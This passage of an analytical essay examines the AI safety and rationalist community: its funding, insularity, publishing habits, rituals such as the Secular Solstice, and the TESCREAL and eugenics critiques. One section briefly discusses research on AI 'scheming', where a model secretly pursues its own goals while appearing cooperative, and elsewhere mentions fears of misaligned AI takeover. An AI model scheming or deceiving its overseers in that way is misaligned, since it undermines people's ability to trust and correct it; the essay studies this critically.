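Many Americans were uneasy about AI before any of these campaigns. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44% said they were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. The figure was 55% in January 2023, two months before the call for a pause. Films may have influenced these answers more than LessWrong did, since very few respondents can have read Yudkowsky.

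Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked a broader question, whether Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. The share who said they were rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, and was still about half in June 2025. ChatGPT was about two weeks old at the time of the December survey. Over the next few months, millions of people began using chatbots and the extinction statement appeared, so the polls cannot separate the two effects. But nearly two more years of warnings did not raise the number further. Few people treated AI as urgent either, since fewer than one American in a hundred named technology as the country's main problem at the end of 2025. The anger of 2026 began with data centres, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that Americans were souring on AI over jobs and power bills long before extinction became a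 mainstream subject.

Some of the scientists who give the fear its authority also came to it from outside the community. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, half a century before the Singularity Institute was founded. Hinton left Google in 2023 because progress in language models had persuaded him that machines might soon outthink people. After Coxon's resignation he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction was "not unreasonable". Bengio changed his mind in 2023 and repeated his warning in May 2026. He now has some ties to the community, because Tallinn and Open Philanthropy helped fund the safety laboratory he started in 2025.

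Not all scientists outside the community agree with them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the 2023 call for a pause and worries about cyberattacks and disinformation, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. But Hinton and Bengio would very probably keep warning people even if every rationalist stopped, and the public would still be uneasy.

Without the community, governments would find it harder to act on that unease, because the community and its donors have trained many of the staff who understand the subject and helped to write or promote some of the main bills. Other groups are starting to do this work for their own reasons. Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader in 1971, responded to Coxon by demanding federal safeguards, because it does not trust companies to slow down voluntarily.

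## How insular is the community, and does it harm their judgement?

Agreement among a hundred people is strong evidence only if they didn't all get their opinion from the same place. Critics say many people who fear extinction from AI got theirs from the same place, because they read the same books, depend on the same donors and often live together. Much of this can be checked. A community is insular if its members resemble one another, rely on a few funders, publish and cite mainly within the group, and seldom let outsiders correct their mistakes.

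### Who belongs?

In 2024, 2,078 people answered the main survey of effective altruists. About 69% were men, 75% were white, and the median age was 31. Of those who named a university, nearly 30% had attended one of the 25 highest-ranked. Seventy per cent placed themselves on the left and fewer than 5% on the right, and a quarter were vegan. Earlier respondents were slightly less varied, as 76% were men in 2014 and 88.5% were white in 2017. Committed members are probably more likely to answer, so nobody knows how well the respondents represent the whole movement.

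LessWrong's own survey is less reliable. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) counted 558 responses, compared with 3,083 in 2016 and only 61 in 2020. The median respondent was 29, and 86% of respondents were under 40. In *Rat Traps*, the critic Sheon Han cites a 2024 survey of Scott Alexander's readers in which 35% called themselves liberal, 30% social democratic and about 20% libertarian. In the 2002 poll of the Extropians' list, 56% were libertarians or anarchists, so the rationalists have moved well away from the Extropians' politics.

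A young, highly educated and mostly male group is not unusual in computing, where women earn fewer than one in four American bachelor's degrees. How people enter the field is better evidence of insularity. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports a 2023 survey in which 329 people named their four main influences without being prompted. A quarter named a university group, 20% the careers charity 80,000 Hours, 12% effective altruist conferences and 11% Yudkowsky's writing. Physicists usually enter their field through degree courses taught by thousands of unrelated teachers, whereas many AI safety researchers came through a few organisations that share an outlook.

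### Who pays?

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

Coefficient Giving and donors with similar views also fund training programmes such as MATS, and Coefficient Giving has long been the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. The same donor may therefore fund the website that persuades a student to enter the field, the course that trains her and the non-profit that hires her. University research has also depended on this money. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for AI safety at Berkeley in 2016, Open Philanthropy provided about $5.5 million.

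Coefficient Giving's $205 million is an unknown share of the field's funding, because AI companies also spend heavily on safety research and rarely publish the amount. But a researcher who wants to be independent of the companies has few other places to apply for money, since American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment. If she concluded that the danger from AI was small, she would give her funder a reason to spend its money elsewhere.

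Personal ties make conflicts of interest more likely. Forecasters with many different views rely on measurements from METR, which began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Transformer reports that Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, and that METR has hired people from AI companies and from effective altruist funders. The people Transformer interviewed generally thought researchers handled such conflicts in good faith. Academics often marry one another too, but in AI safety the funders, evaluators and companies under evaluation all recruit from the same small circles in the Bay Area and London.

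### Ahmed's study

Shazeda Ahmed often met effective altruists while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. In 2022 she saw Sam Bankman-Fried funding their projects and wanted to know how his money would spread their ideas. In 2024 she and four colleagues from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, published *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*.

Ahmed and colleagues began with grants from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and with 80,000 Hours, then studied four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people concerned with existential risk now form one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Each activity supports the others. In their example, a student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*,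 follows the forums, and takes a job building language models. She reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time, and eventually realises that the people who shaped her career also influence companies, journalists and governments.

In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that the community's members came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They read a short list of books by Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord. They posted research without peer review and built on one another's work very quickly. She found most of her interviewees "very earnest", and not all of them called themselves effective altruists.

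Forecasting sites combine members' opinions into a single number, which a journalist may mistake for a measurement. Prizes can make this worse by discouraging forecasters from sharing their reasoning. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize. The first round attracted few forecasts, so the organisers required participants to publish at least three comments. But sharing a good argument helped competitors for the prize, and one of the ten best forecasters admitted to commenting less for that reason.

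Essay prizes can also bring in criticism. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimate of the risk from AI, but the fund collapsed before it could award the money. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and split $225,000 among six essays. One of the two top prizes went to economists who argued that interest rates showed no sign that investors expected AGI soon, and the other went to a critic of the argument that human evolution shows how AI will suddenly escape control. A funder that pays people to disagree with it is open to some criticism, although it still chooses the question and the judges.

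Ahmed also criticised the community for hiding its connections. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. Some computer science professors had accepted FTX money as an ordinary grant without asking what its donors wanted to promote. The complaint is serious because readers who don't know about a shared funder will count two dependent opinions as independent.

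Ahmed and colleagues make a good case that the network exists, but they did not measure how often its members are wrong or compare it with other young fields, which tend to have their own favourite books, meetings and patrons. Their critique also came from a close group. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, and the issue's editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Several contributors had struggled to publish elsewhere, and the editors wanted a "supportive" process.

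### Where they publish

Anyone can read LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers publish first. A post there may attract detailed criticism within hours. But to become a member of the Alignment Forum, a writer must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. The moderators say a job in AI alignment is not enough.

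David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not write for machine-learning conferences. According to Transformer, they said that they were too busy, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that "all the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The last answer is the most worrying, because researchers cannot know in advance who outside their circle will spot a mistake.

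There are better reasons to avoid journals. Reviewers are slow and unpaid, and some have a chatbot do the reviewing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Most machine-learning researchers now also post papers online before review. But other specialists in their subject usually see those papers and may never look at LessWrong.

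The writing also keeps outsiders away. Han, who enjoyed reading rationalist blogs for years, complains that the bloggers rely on the same vocabulary, the same few books and one another's posts. He calls this an "ouroboric citation circle", after the mythical snake that eats its own tail, but gives no count of citations. Jargon can save specialists time, but it also makes arguments harder for outsiders to check and old ideas easier to mistake for new ones.

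### The gap between safety and ethics

AI ethics researchers work mainly on present harms, such as wrongful arrests based on face recognition, and many complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms. Some safety researchers reply that calls for justice are hard to turn into instructions for an engineer.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They sorted authors into the same categories based on their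 papers, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp. The two camps are of similar size, so the figure would be about 50% if people chose their co-authors without regard to camp. The separation is real, but the 83.1% seems to leave out the 51% of the 4,564 authors who were mixed. The in-group shares that Roytburg and Miller give for each camp, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, match the 83.1% exactly if the calculation ignores every collaboration that involves a mixed author. However, a single keyword from the other camp's list could make an author mixed, so some mixed authors may have had little contact with the other camp.

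Roytburg and Miller also compared the network with versions in which they had shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and ethics authors linked within five steps of co-authorship | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest routes between the camps that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest routes that pass through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |

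The first row shows about a fifth fewer links than chance would produce, a moderate gap. The concentration in the other two rows is nearly as high when the labels are meaningless, because a few prolific authors connect most of the network whatever their subject. These rows are therefore much weaker evidence than they look for Roytburg and Miller's claim that contact between the camps depends on a few people.

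The study covers only co-authorship, so it cannot show whether the camps read or cite each other. It also leaves out journals, preprints, company reports and LessWrong, and it includes many safety researchers with no tie to the rationalists. It is therefore better evidence of a division within academic AI research than of how closed this community is.

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17, and found that those with technical backgrounds collaborated across disciplines less than the others. They recruited participants mainly through a conference that exists to bring safety and ethics together, so the wider field may be more divided than their sample.

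### How closeness could mislead

Statisticians have a simple way to show why shared influences matter. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Their average is then as informative as the average of this many independent people:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

A hundred people with a correlation of 0.1 have an effective number of about nine, meaning they are equivalent to about nine independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about two. Adding more people then hardly helps, and even a million would be equivalent to no more than two. Nobody has measured *r* for AI safety researchers, but shared reading, training and friends should all raise it.

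Deference can also lead a listener to count the same judgement twice, if a newcomer adopts a respected writer's estimate of the risk from AI and then repeats it as her own. Han thinks the rationalists are turning into a fandom in which Scott Alexander is "a father figure whose approval everyone craves".

Insularity could affect experiments on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace believed his chimpanzee, Nim, was making sentences until he studied the videotapes and saw that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts. Summerfield's team thought AI researchers might likewise see what they expected to see. In a passage quoted by Transformer,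 they wrote that most papers claiming to find scheming came from "a small set of overlapping authors" who already believed that AGI might be near.

The warning is a reason for anyone who doubts the findings to repeat the experiments, but it doesn't show that the findings are false. Summerfield's institute had hired from the community, so his paper is also evidence that people close to the field can criticise it.

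Funders and admired laboratories can also direct too many people towards one method. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers. Researchers who had long studied language models complained that newcomers ignored their conferences and reinvented their methods. Google DeepMind has since scaled back some of its interpretability work. Any field may follow a fashion and then abandon it, but a field with few funders has fewer people to pay for an alternative.

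### Were they right when outsiders were wrong?

Insularity can also protect a good idea. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared their reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A young researcher who depended on those academics for a job had good reason to choose another subject. The community gave such researchers money, colleagues and readers, and its members later predicted recent AI progress better than most experts.

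Covid-19 is a useful second case because it had nothing to do with AI. Han, otherwise a severe critic, credits the rationalists with understanding how serious the disease was while the rest of the world played it down. Some were worried in January 2020. At the end of February the blogger Jacob Falkovich urged readers to prepare, in a post called "Seeing the Smoke". The title alludes to an experiment in which people sat still in a room filling with smoke because the others seemed calm. Falkovich thought his readers were waiting for permission to be alarmed.

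The rationalists were ahead of many newspapers and politicians, but not of some health authorities. The World Health Organization had declared an international emergency on 30 January. On 25 February, days before Falkovich's post, an American health official warned that disruption to everyday life might be severe. The community deserves credit for listening to the right outsiders early, which an entirely closed group would not have done.

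In both cases, members were willing to take a strange possibility seriously before it was respectable. In the 1990s, the same willingness led some of them to expect a nanotechnology war, when outsiders were right to be calm. The community seems better at noticing neglected subjects than at checking its own answers about them. Insularity probably helps members notice these subjects, because they worry less about looking foolish, but it makes checking the answers harder.

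The timeline model behind *AI 2027* is a good example of how the community checks its work. More than a hundred people commented on drafts of the scenario, which came out in April 2025. In June a sceptical physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, including on the community's own forums. The forecasters did not try to silence him. They accepted that a graph they had circulated did not match their model, and later revised the model. But Vice-President Vance had read the scenario before the correction, and a hostile reviewer might have found the problems before publication.

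### Disagreement inside and newcomers since 2023

The community's defenders point out that its members argue constantly in public. Some also bet money on their disagreements, as Yudkowsky did with Caplan. Han calls members of the community "masochists who love self-criticism". *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* reports 17 interviews with people in the field. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more opposition to such views than expected.

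Members' estimates of the risk of extinction range from about 1% to near-certainty, so they have not all copied one person's number. But someone who decides that AGI is centuries away, or that alignment is easy, has little reason to stay in a field that assumes the opposite. Those who remain may argue fiercely about other questions but not about the assumptions that brought them there.

Newcomers could change this. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that AI safety is now a popular subject in computer science departments. Britain's AI Security Institute started a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025, which gave researchers another possible source of funding. Bo and colleagues say that the field has responded to its critics by doing more work on governance and on how whole systems fail. Some members want it to broaden further. Transformer's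 *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement may not get what it wants without a wider base.

If thousands of newcomers take the same courses from the same mentors, they may still tend to make the same mistakes, so growth alone does not make the community's opinions independent.

### Rules for research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code of conduct to make mistakes easier to find. Keivan Navaie, who works at Lancaster University, argues that safety researchers need stricter standards than other AI researchers because they try to show that something will not happen. A chatbot that answers correctly 99.9% of the time is impressive, but one of its rare wrong answers may be disastrous.

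The code has eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, publish failed results, and disclose their funding and conflicts of interest. These disclosures would address Ahmed's complaint about hidden connections. For any major safety claim, researchers would commission at least one independent team to try to refute it, and they would publish that team's report alongside their own paper. They would also label speculation clearly and keep a list of what they do not know. They could withhold dangerous or commercially secret details if they said what was missing, why, and how a reviewer might gain access.

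Reviewers would score a paper from 0 to 2 on each principle. In a trial on eight alignment papers, the raters' agreement was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so different people can score papers in much the same way. Nobody has yet shown that papers with high scores are more often right.

Navaie also examined ten alignment papers for signs of the problems he wanted to solve.

| What the paper contained | Share of the ten papers |
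|---|---|
| A serious statement of limits or remaining risk | 90% |
| Tests of the worst case or against an adversary | 40% |
| Enough disclosure for others to examine the work | 10% |
| Complete reporting of results | 10% |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0% |

These papers suggest that researchers in the field are much better at admitting doubt than at arranging for others to test their claims. But the sample was only ten papers, and Navaie graded them all himself. He calculates that the true rate of independent verification could be as high as 28%. He did not grade a matching set of ordinary machine-learning papers, where independent replication is also rare, so the result does not show that AI safety researchers are unusually careless.

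Following the code would take time, which people who expect AGI within a few years are reluctant to spend. A laboratory that adopted it alone would also publish later than its rivals and expose more of its mistakes, as Navaie recognises. But the field's dependence on a few donors could help. Coefficient Giving could require an outside test of major safety claims as a condition of its grants, and pay people who have never worked in AI safety to carry it out.

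## Is the movement a secular religion, and does it descend from eugenics?

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres introduced the term TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they treat as one bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians think the singularity would be good and want to help bring it about. Cosmists, of whom Ben Goertzel is the best known, hope that people will merge with machines and spread through the universe.

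Gebru and Torres say that the bundle works like a religion and that it continues the eugenics of the twentieth century. These charges need different evidence. A person can hope for a heaven built by machines without caring about anyone's genes. Eugenics, for its part, also attracted followers of traditional religion, and in the 1920s American clergymen competed for prizes for the best sermon on it.

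### Heaven, hell and the last days

Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian, left that faith and became a transhumanist. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), transhumanism filled what Torres calls "a religion-shaped hole". Torres has since left transhumanism too and now compares it with Christianity almost point by point.

| Christian belief | Counterpart |
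|---|---|
| Eternal life | An end to ageing |
| Resurrection | Cryonics |
| The Rapture | The singularity |
| The Last Judgment | An AI apocalypse |
| Heaven | A civilisation without suffering, spread among the stars |

Some transhumanists noticed the likeness long before. In 2002 Hughes called the singularity "a vision of techno-Rapture" and thought it suited libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it required no collective action. In a poll that year, people on the Extropians' list expected the next great upheaval in 2017, on average, and only 21% expected none.

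Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, made a more careful comparison in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, which sets popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil beside ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, the writers are unhappy with a world where bodies are weak and die, and they expect a new world soon where people will live on in better bodies. In Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*, Geraci says the language has hardly changed since he began studying it, but "what was once very weird is kind of everywhere". He thinks one reason is that company heads now have a financial incentive to say that AGI is near.

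Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion, has written about Roko's basilisk, the rationalist idea that most resembles hell. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko imagined a future superintelligence that would punish everyone who had known it might exist and had not helped to build it. Fear of the punishment would supposedly make people help now. Singler compared this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. Both arguments have the same flaw, since one can just as easily imagine a being that punishes the people who obeyed.

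Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, deleted the post and banned the subject for years. He later said that he had never thought the argument correct. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* treats the episode as a sign of faith and calls him "a kind of prophetic hero", but a post that he suppressed is poor evidence of what LessWrong's members believe.

Insiders also use religious language, often as a joke. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026), Avital Balwit, Dario Amodei's chief of staff, writes that people at Bay Area parties talk about AI researchers "building God", but that nobody she has met means it literally.

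### The Secular Solstice

The rationalists have a ritual called the Secular Solstice. Raymond Arnold, a web developer and former Catholic, invented it in 2011, when he and 19 friends met in a New York apartment lit by oil lamps, plasma balls and lightsabers. The songs and speeches move from light into darkness and back. Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* reports that people now hold versions of it in several American states, Canada, Britain, New Zealand and Russia. Arnold had hoped that atheists in general would adopt the holiday, but it has remained mostly a rationalist one.

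On 6 December 2025 nearly 500 people filled a music hall in Berkeley for the Bay Area's Solstice. The guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI and Redwood Research. A band and a 28-member choir named after Thomas Bayes led the singing, which began with Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life". One speaker described having a dead friend frozen. The chandeliers dimmed with each sombre item, until Arnold sat in the dark at the edge of the stage and whispered, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He had returned to host because he thought this might be the last Solstice. Duncan reports that Arnold put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50%, and that the evening included a gathering around a firepit for people who needed comfort.

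Then the lights came up. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read his version of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about the atomic bomb. He urged people to be working, teaching, singing or playing with children when the AI comes. Yudkowsky stood up and said, "Going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue." The last song imagined a distant day when people leave Earth and wave goodbye to a dying sun.

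Arnold has called himself a "village priest". Anna Tchetchetkine, who helps direct the choir, says the event feels sacred to her, though she is less sure of doom than Arnold is. A few people told Arnold that the evening had annoyed or alienated them, and he said afterwards that making AI pessimism the theme every year would be unhealthy.

Not everyone who attends Secular Solstice is an atheist. A Christian who lives in a rationalist group house and works in an AI safety office wrote *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice* after about five people asked for a churchgoer's opinion of the event. The writer disagreed with its overall story and suggested modest changes. A LessWrong reader replied that hostility to religion was "a feature of the rationalist community, not a bug" and that rejecting faith was an unofficial test of full membership.

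Reporters have sometimes taken the comparison further than the evidence allows. In *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, Metz (2025) describes Lighthaven, a conference venue for hire, as a "temple", complete with stained-glass windows. Another part of the article, which appears in Engaged Dharma (2025), quotes the anthropologist Mollie Gleiberman, who says that the rationalists and effective altruists built a "vast, well-funded ecosystem" to spread their ideology. She is right about the funding, but political parties also build well-funded networks to spread their ideologies.

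### What does the likeness prove?

A forecaster's rituals have no bearing on whether the forecast is true. An essay from the Social Science Research Council discusses fears of AI alongside a list of more than 200 dated predictions of apocalyptic events. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of success after *n* failures as 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). After 200 failures, the next prediction would have about a 0.5% chance of coming true.

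But the rule assumes that all the predictions are of one kind. Many of the old prophets worked from scripture or visions, so their failures are little evidence against an argument based on how companies train machines. Nor could such a list include a correct prediction of extinction, since nobody would be left to record it. Although the list gives good reason to distrust confident dates, it is a weak reason to dismiss the danger.

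Hughes made better use of the comparison in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. He argued that people who expect a utopia or an apocalypse tend to overestimate or underestimate risks and to become fatalistic about them. Someone who knows about these tendencies can look for them and then judge the evidence separately.

Most people who campaign about AI are not fatalists. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes research in which people who thought divine forces control the apocalypse were less likely to support preventive measures. Rationalists who fear AI think people are creating the danger and could stop, so they lobby for treaties and do research. They also revise their predicted dates, as Kokotajlo did in both directions within about a year. Hughes's description fits the Extropians of 2002 better,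 because many of them expected the singularity to arrive without political effort and dismissed talk of catastrophe.

A community that supplies friends, songs and a purpose makes it painful for members to give up the beliefs that hold it together. This likeness to religion gives outsiders another reason not to treat members' agreement as fully independent. Political movements have the same problem. Hughes pointed out that Marx's revolution is also a sudden, worldwide break, after which nobody can say what society will look like.

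In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, asks whether the promised heaven is possible, which is a more useful question. He describes the shared creed of Silicon Valley's futurists as an ideology of technological salvation that reduces every problem to one technology can solve, suits companies that need endless growth, and offers escape from all limits, including death. Becker argues that physics and biology rule out much of this. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would rise about tenfold each century, and in less than 4,000 years people would need more power than all the stars in the observable universe produce.

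This is a sound objection to endless growth, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could outthink people in the next ten years. Becker's doubts that AGI was close now look weaker than his doubts about cities on Mars.

### From Julian Huxley to AGI

Gebru and Torres published their full argument about eugenics in April 2024, in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Ahmed's study of the AI safety community. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises it. The main steps are these:

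1. Followers of the Victorian scientist Francis Galton tried to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. Twentieth-century eugenicists then developed transhumanism, and the other six ideologies are closely connected to it.
2. The same people turn up in several of the seven movements, and billionaires including Musk, Thiel, Tallinn and Moskovitz have paid for them.
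3. Members share the old eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ, and some share their prejudices.
4. These beliefs drive the race to build AGI, which harms people now, and poor and marginalised people most.

Good evidence supports the first step. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. *‘More evolved than you’* recounts that in a 1929 book, Huxley, H. G. Wells and Wells's son called eugenics essential to counter a rise in "defectives". *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how Hermann Muller, a geneticist of the same generation, promoted artificial insemination with the sperm of men he thought superior. In his own history of transhumanism, Bostrom counts Huxley among its forerunners.

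It is less clear that the Extropians learned anything from Huxley. Hughes's 2002 account of the word "transhuman" starts with FM-2030 in 1966, and More wrote his own definition of transhumanism in 1990. The University of Fribourg notes that Huxley was also UNESCO's first director-general, a founding member of the World Wildlife Fund and the first president of the British Humanist Association. Few people think his role in the fund discredits wildlife conservation.

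*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the EA Forum, traces the language that the critics Gebru and Torres use about millenarianism to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century. An idea's ancestry does not refute it, whether the idea belongs to the movement or to its critics, but it can suggest where to look for inherited mistakes. The obvious place to look is the habit of ranking people by intelligence.

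### Bostrom's message and the blogs

In 1996 Bostrom, then a graduate student, wrote to the Extropians' list that "Blacks are more stupid than whites". He said he thought this was true, and used a racial slur while discussing how other people would hear it. In January 2023, after learning that someone was searching the archives, he published the message himself with an apology. He called the message disgusting and said that it had never represented his views and that he had apologised within a day of sending it.

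Torres, who had found the message, complained in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Bostrom had apologised for the slur but had not taken back the claim about race and intelligence. Torres is largely right. Bostrom blamed unequal education, nutrition and health care for some differences in ability, but on whether genes contribute to differences between groups, he said only that it was not his field. He later reported that Oxford investigators had judged his apology sincere and did not consider him a racist.

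Another piece of Torres's evidence is weaker. Torres quotes a 2002 paper on existential risks in which Bostrom considers whether less intellectual people might have so many children that humanity becomes "less brainy but more fertile". Bostrom mostly dismissed this old eugenicist worry in the same passage, writing that IQ scores had been rising for a century and that evolution was far too slow to matter. But he dismissed it partly because he expected parents to be able to choose cleverer children.

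Rationalist bloggers still argue about race. In a private 2014 email, which the recipient published in 2021, Scott Alexander wrote that claims of inherited differences between populations were probably partly correct, or at least hard to disprove. In January 2025 he defended the psychologist Richard Lynn's estimates of average IQ by country, many of which critics reject because they rest on small or unrepresentative samples. He said bad health and schooling could explain the low figures, and did not argue for genetic inferiority. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that speakers at the forecasting conference Manifest had racist and misogynistic connections. The organisers defended inviting controversial people, and some effective altruists were appalled.

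Transhumanists had faced an openly racist version of their ideas much earlier. In 2000 Hughes revealed that a ring of linked transhumanist websites included a neo-Nazi one. Most people on the ring's email list abhorred the site, but they could not agree whether to expel it, and the ring's owner closed the whole ring. Its successor banned racist sites. In February 2002 the World Transhumanist Association voted that any doctrine of racial supremacy was incompatible with transhumanism.

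Some leading members have held or entertained ugly views about race, and a community that prides itself on discussing forbidden ideas has given such views a longer hearing than they deserved. That doesn't show that these views produced the ideas about AI. The arguments that Good, Vinge and Bostrom made about superintelligence don't depend on any claim about race or group differences in IQ.

### Choice and coercion

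Gebru and Torres distinguish an older eugenics, in which reformers and governments controlled who had children, from a newer kind in which people use technology to change themselves or their offspring. Transhumanists answer that this difference is decisive. Their 1999 declaration claims a right to enhancement only for "those who so wish", whereas Nazi Germany forcibly sterilised about 400,000 people before the war.

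This answers the most serious part of the charge, because compulsion was the greatest wrong that eugenicists committed, but it doesn't answer all of it. If most parents at a school select embryos for intelligence, the others may feel they have no real choice, and many separate decisions could still produce a society that treats disabled people as mistakes. In 1999 the World Transhumanist Association acknowledged part of the problem, which was that rich families might buy intelligence first and then grow richer. It suggested that a society that found this unacceptable could provide enhancements through social security.

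Eugenics is no longer a remote question for the movement. Duncan objects to a programme for breeding smarter children, which he writes was promoted by an AI institute. Yudkowsky has suggested that people might need to become more intelligent before they can solve alignment. Anyone who holds that view should explain to the public who would choose, who would pay and what would happen to children who turned out ordinary.

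### One ideology or seven?

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan says the acronym has some use, because Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen share many beliefs that would surprise most people, such as that human minds are not unique and that humanity's descendants should settle other stars. A medieval peasant would likewise notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven.

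The ideologies also conflict. Andreessen expects AI to matter as the internet did, while Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone, so they want opposite laws. Extropians distrusted the state, while Hughes wanted it to pay for enhancement. Hughes and Eli Sennesh have called the attack on TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that ignores the long history of left-wing futurism. In 2025, in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, they were still asking what was wrong with the acronym. Lightcone's Oliver Habryka says he has never met a cosmist.

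Torres replies that these are family quarrels. Brennan partly agrees, and told Religion News Service that "the thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran". But Torres's definition makes a family almost too easy to find, since it counts anyone "linked to" more than one of the ideologies. Gebru applied the label even more freely in 2023. She said that Yoshua Bengio had fully aligned himself with the bundle because he had written about rogue AI and cited Bostrom (People of Color in Tech, 2023). If a scientist gets the label for accepting one argument, the label can't explain why he accepted it. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the whole account "highly polemical" and says it ignores other strands in AI's history.

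Gebru and Torres's claim that these beliefs drive the AGI race is too strong. Believers helped start the leading laboratories, but Microsoft, Google and Amazon supplied most of the money, and Torres accepts that the companies wanted profit.

Gebru and Torres's criticisms of general-purpose AI do not depend on its connection to eugenics. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what loads it must carry. Nobody can write a complete specification for a machine that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can show that it is safe for every use. Gebru and Torres would rather have systems built for defined tasks. Developers answer that they can test a general model on many tasks and monitor how people use it, which is true but leaves gaps. Gebru and Torres also criticize the energy these models consume, the treatment of the workers who prepare their data, and companies that talk about saving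 humanity while avoiding responsibility for present damage.

### Whose safety?

Critics suspect that prosperous people worry about extinction because it is the one AI disaster that would reach them. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports this as a common complaint among AI ethics researchers. Max Tegmark gave these critics something to cite when he said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". His claim holds if extinction is certain, but if it is only possible, there is still plenty of reason to care about nearer harms such as wrongful arrests.

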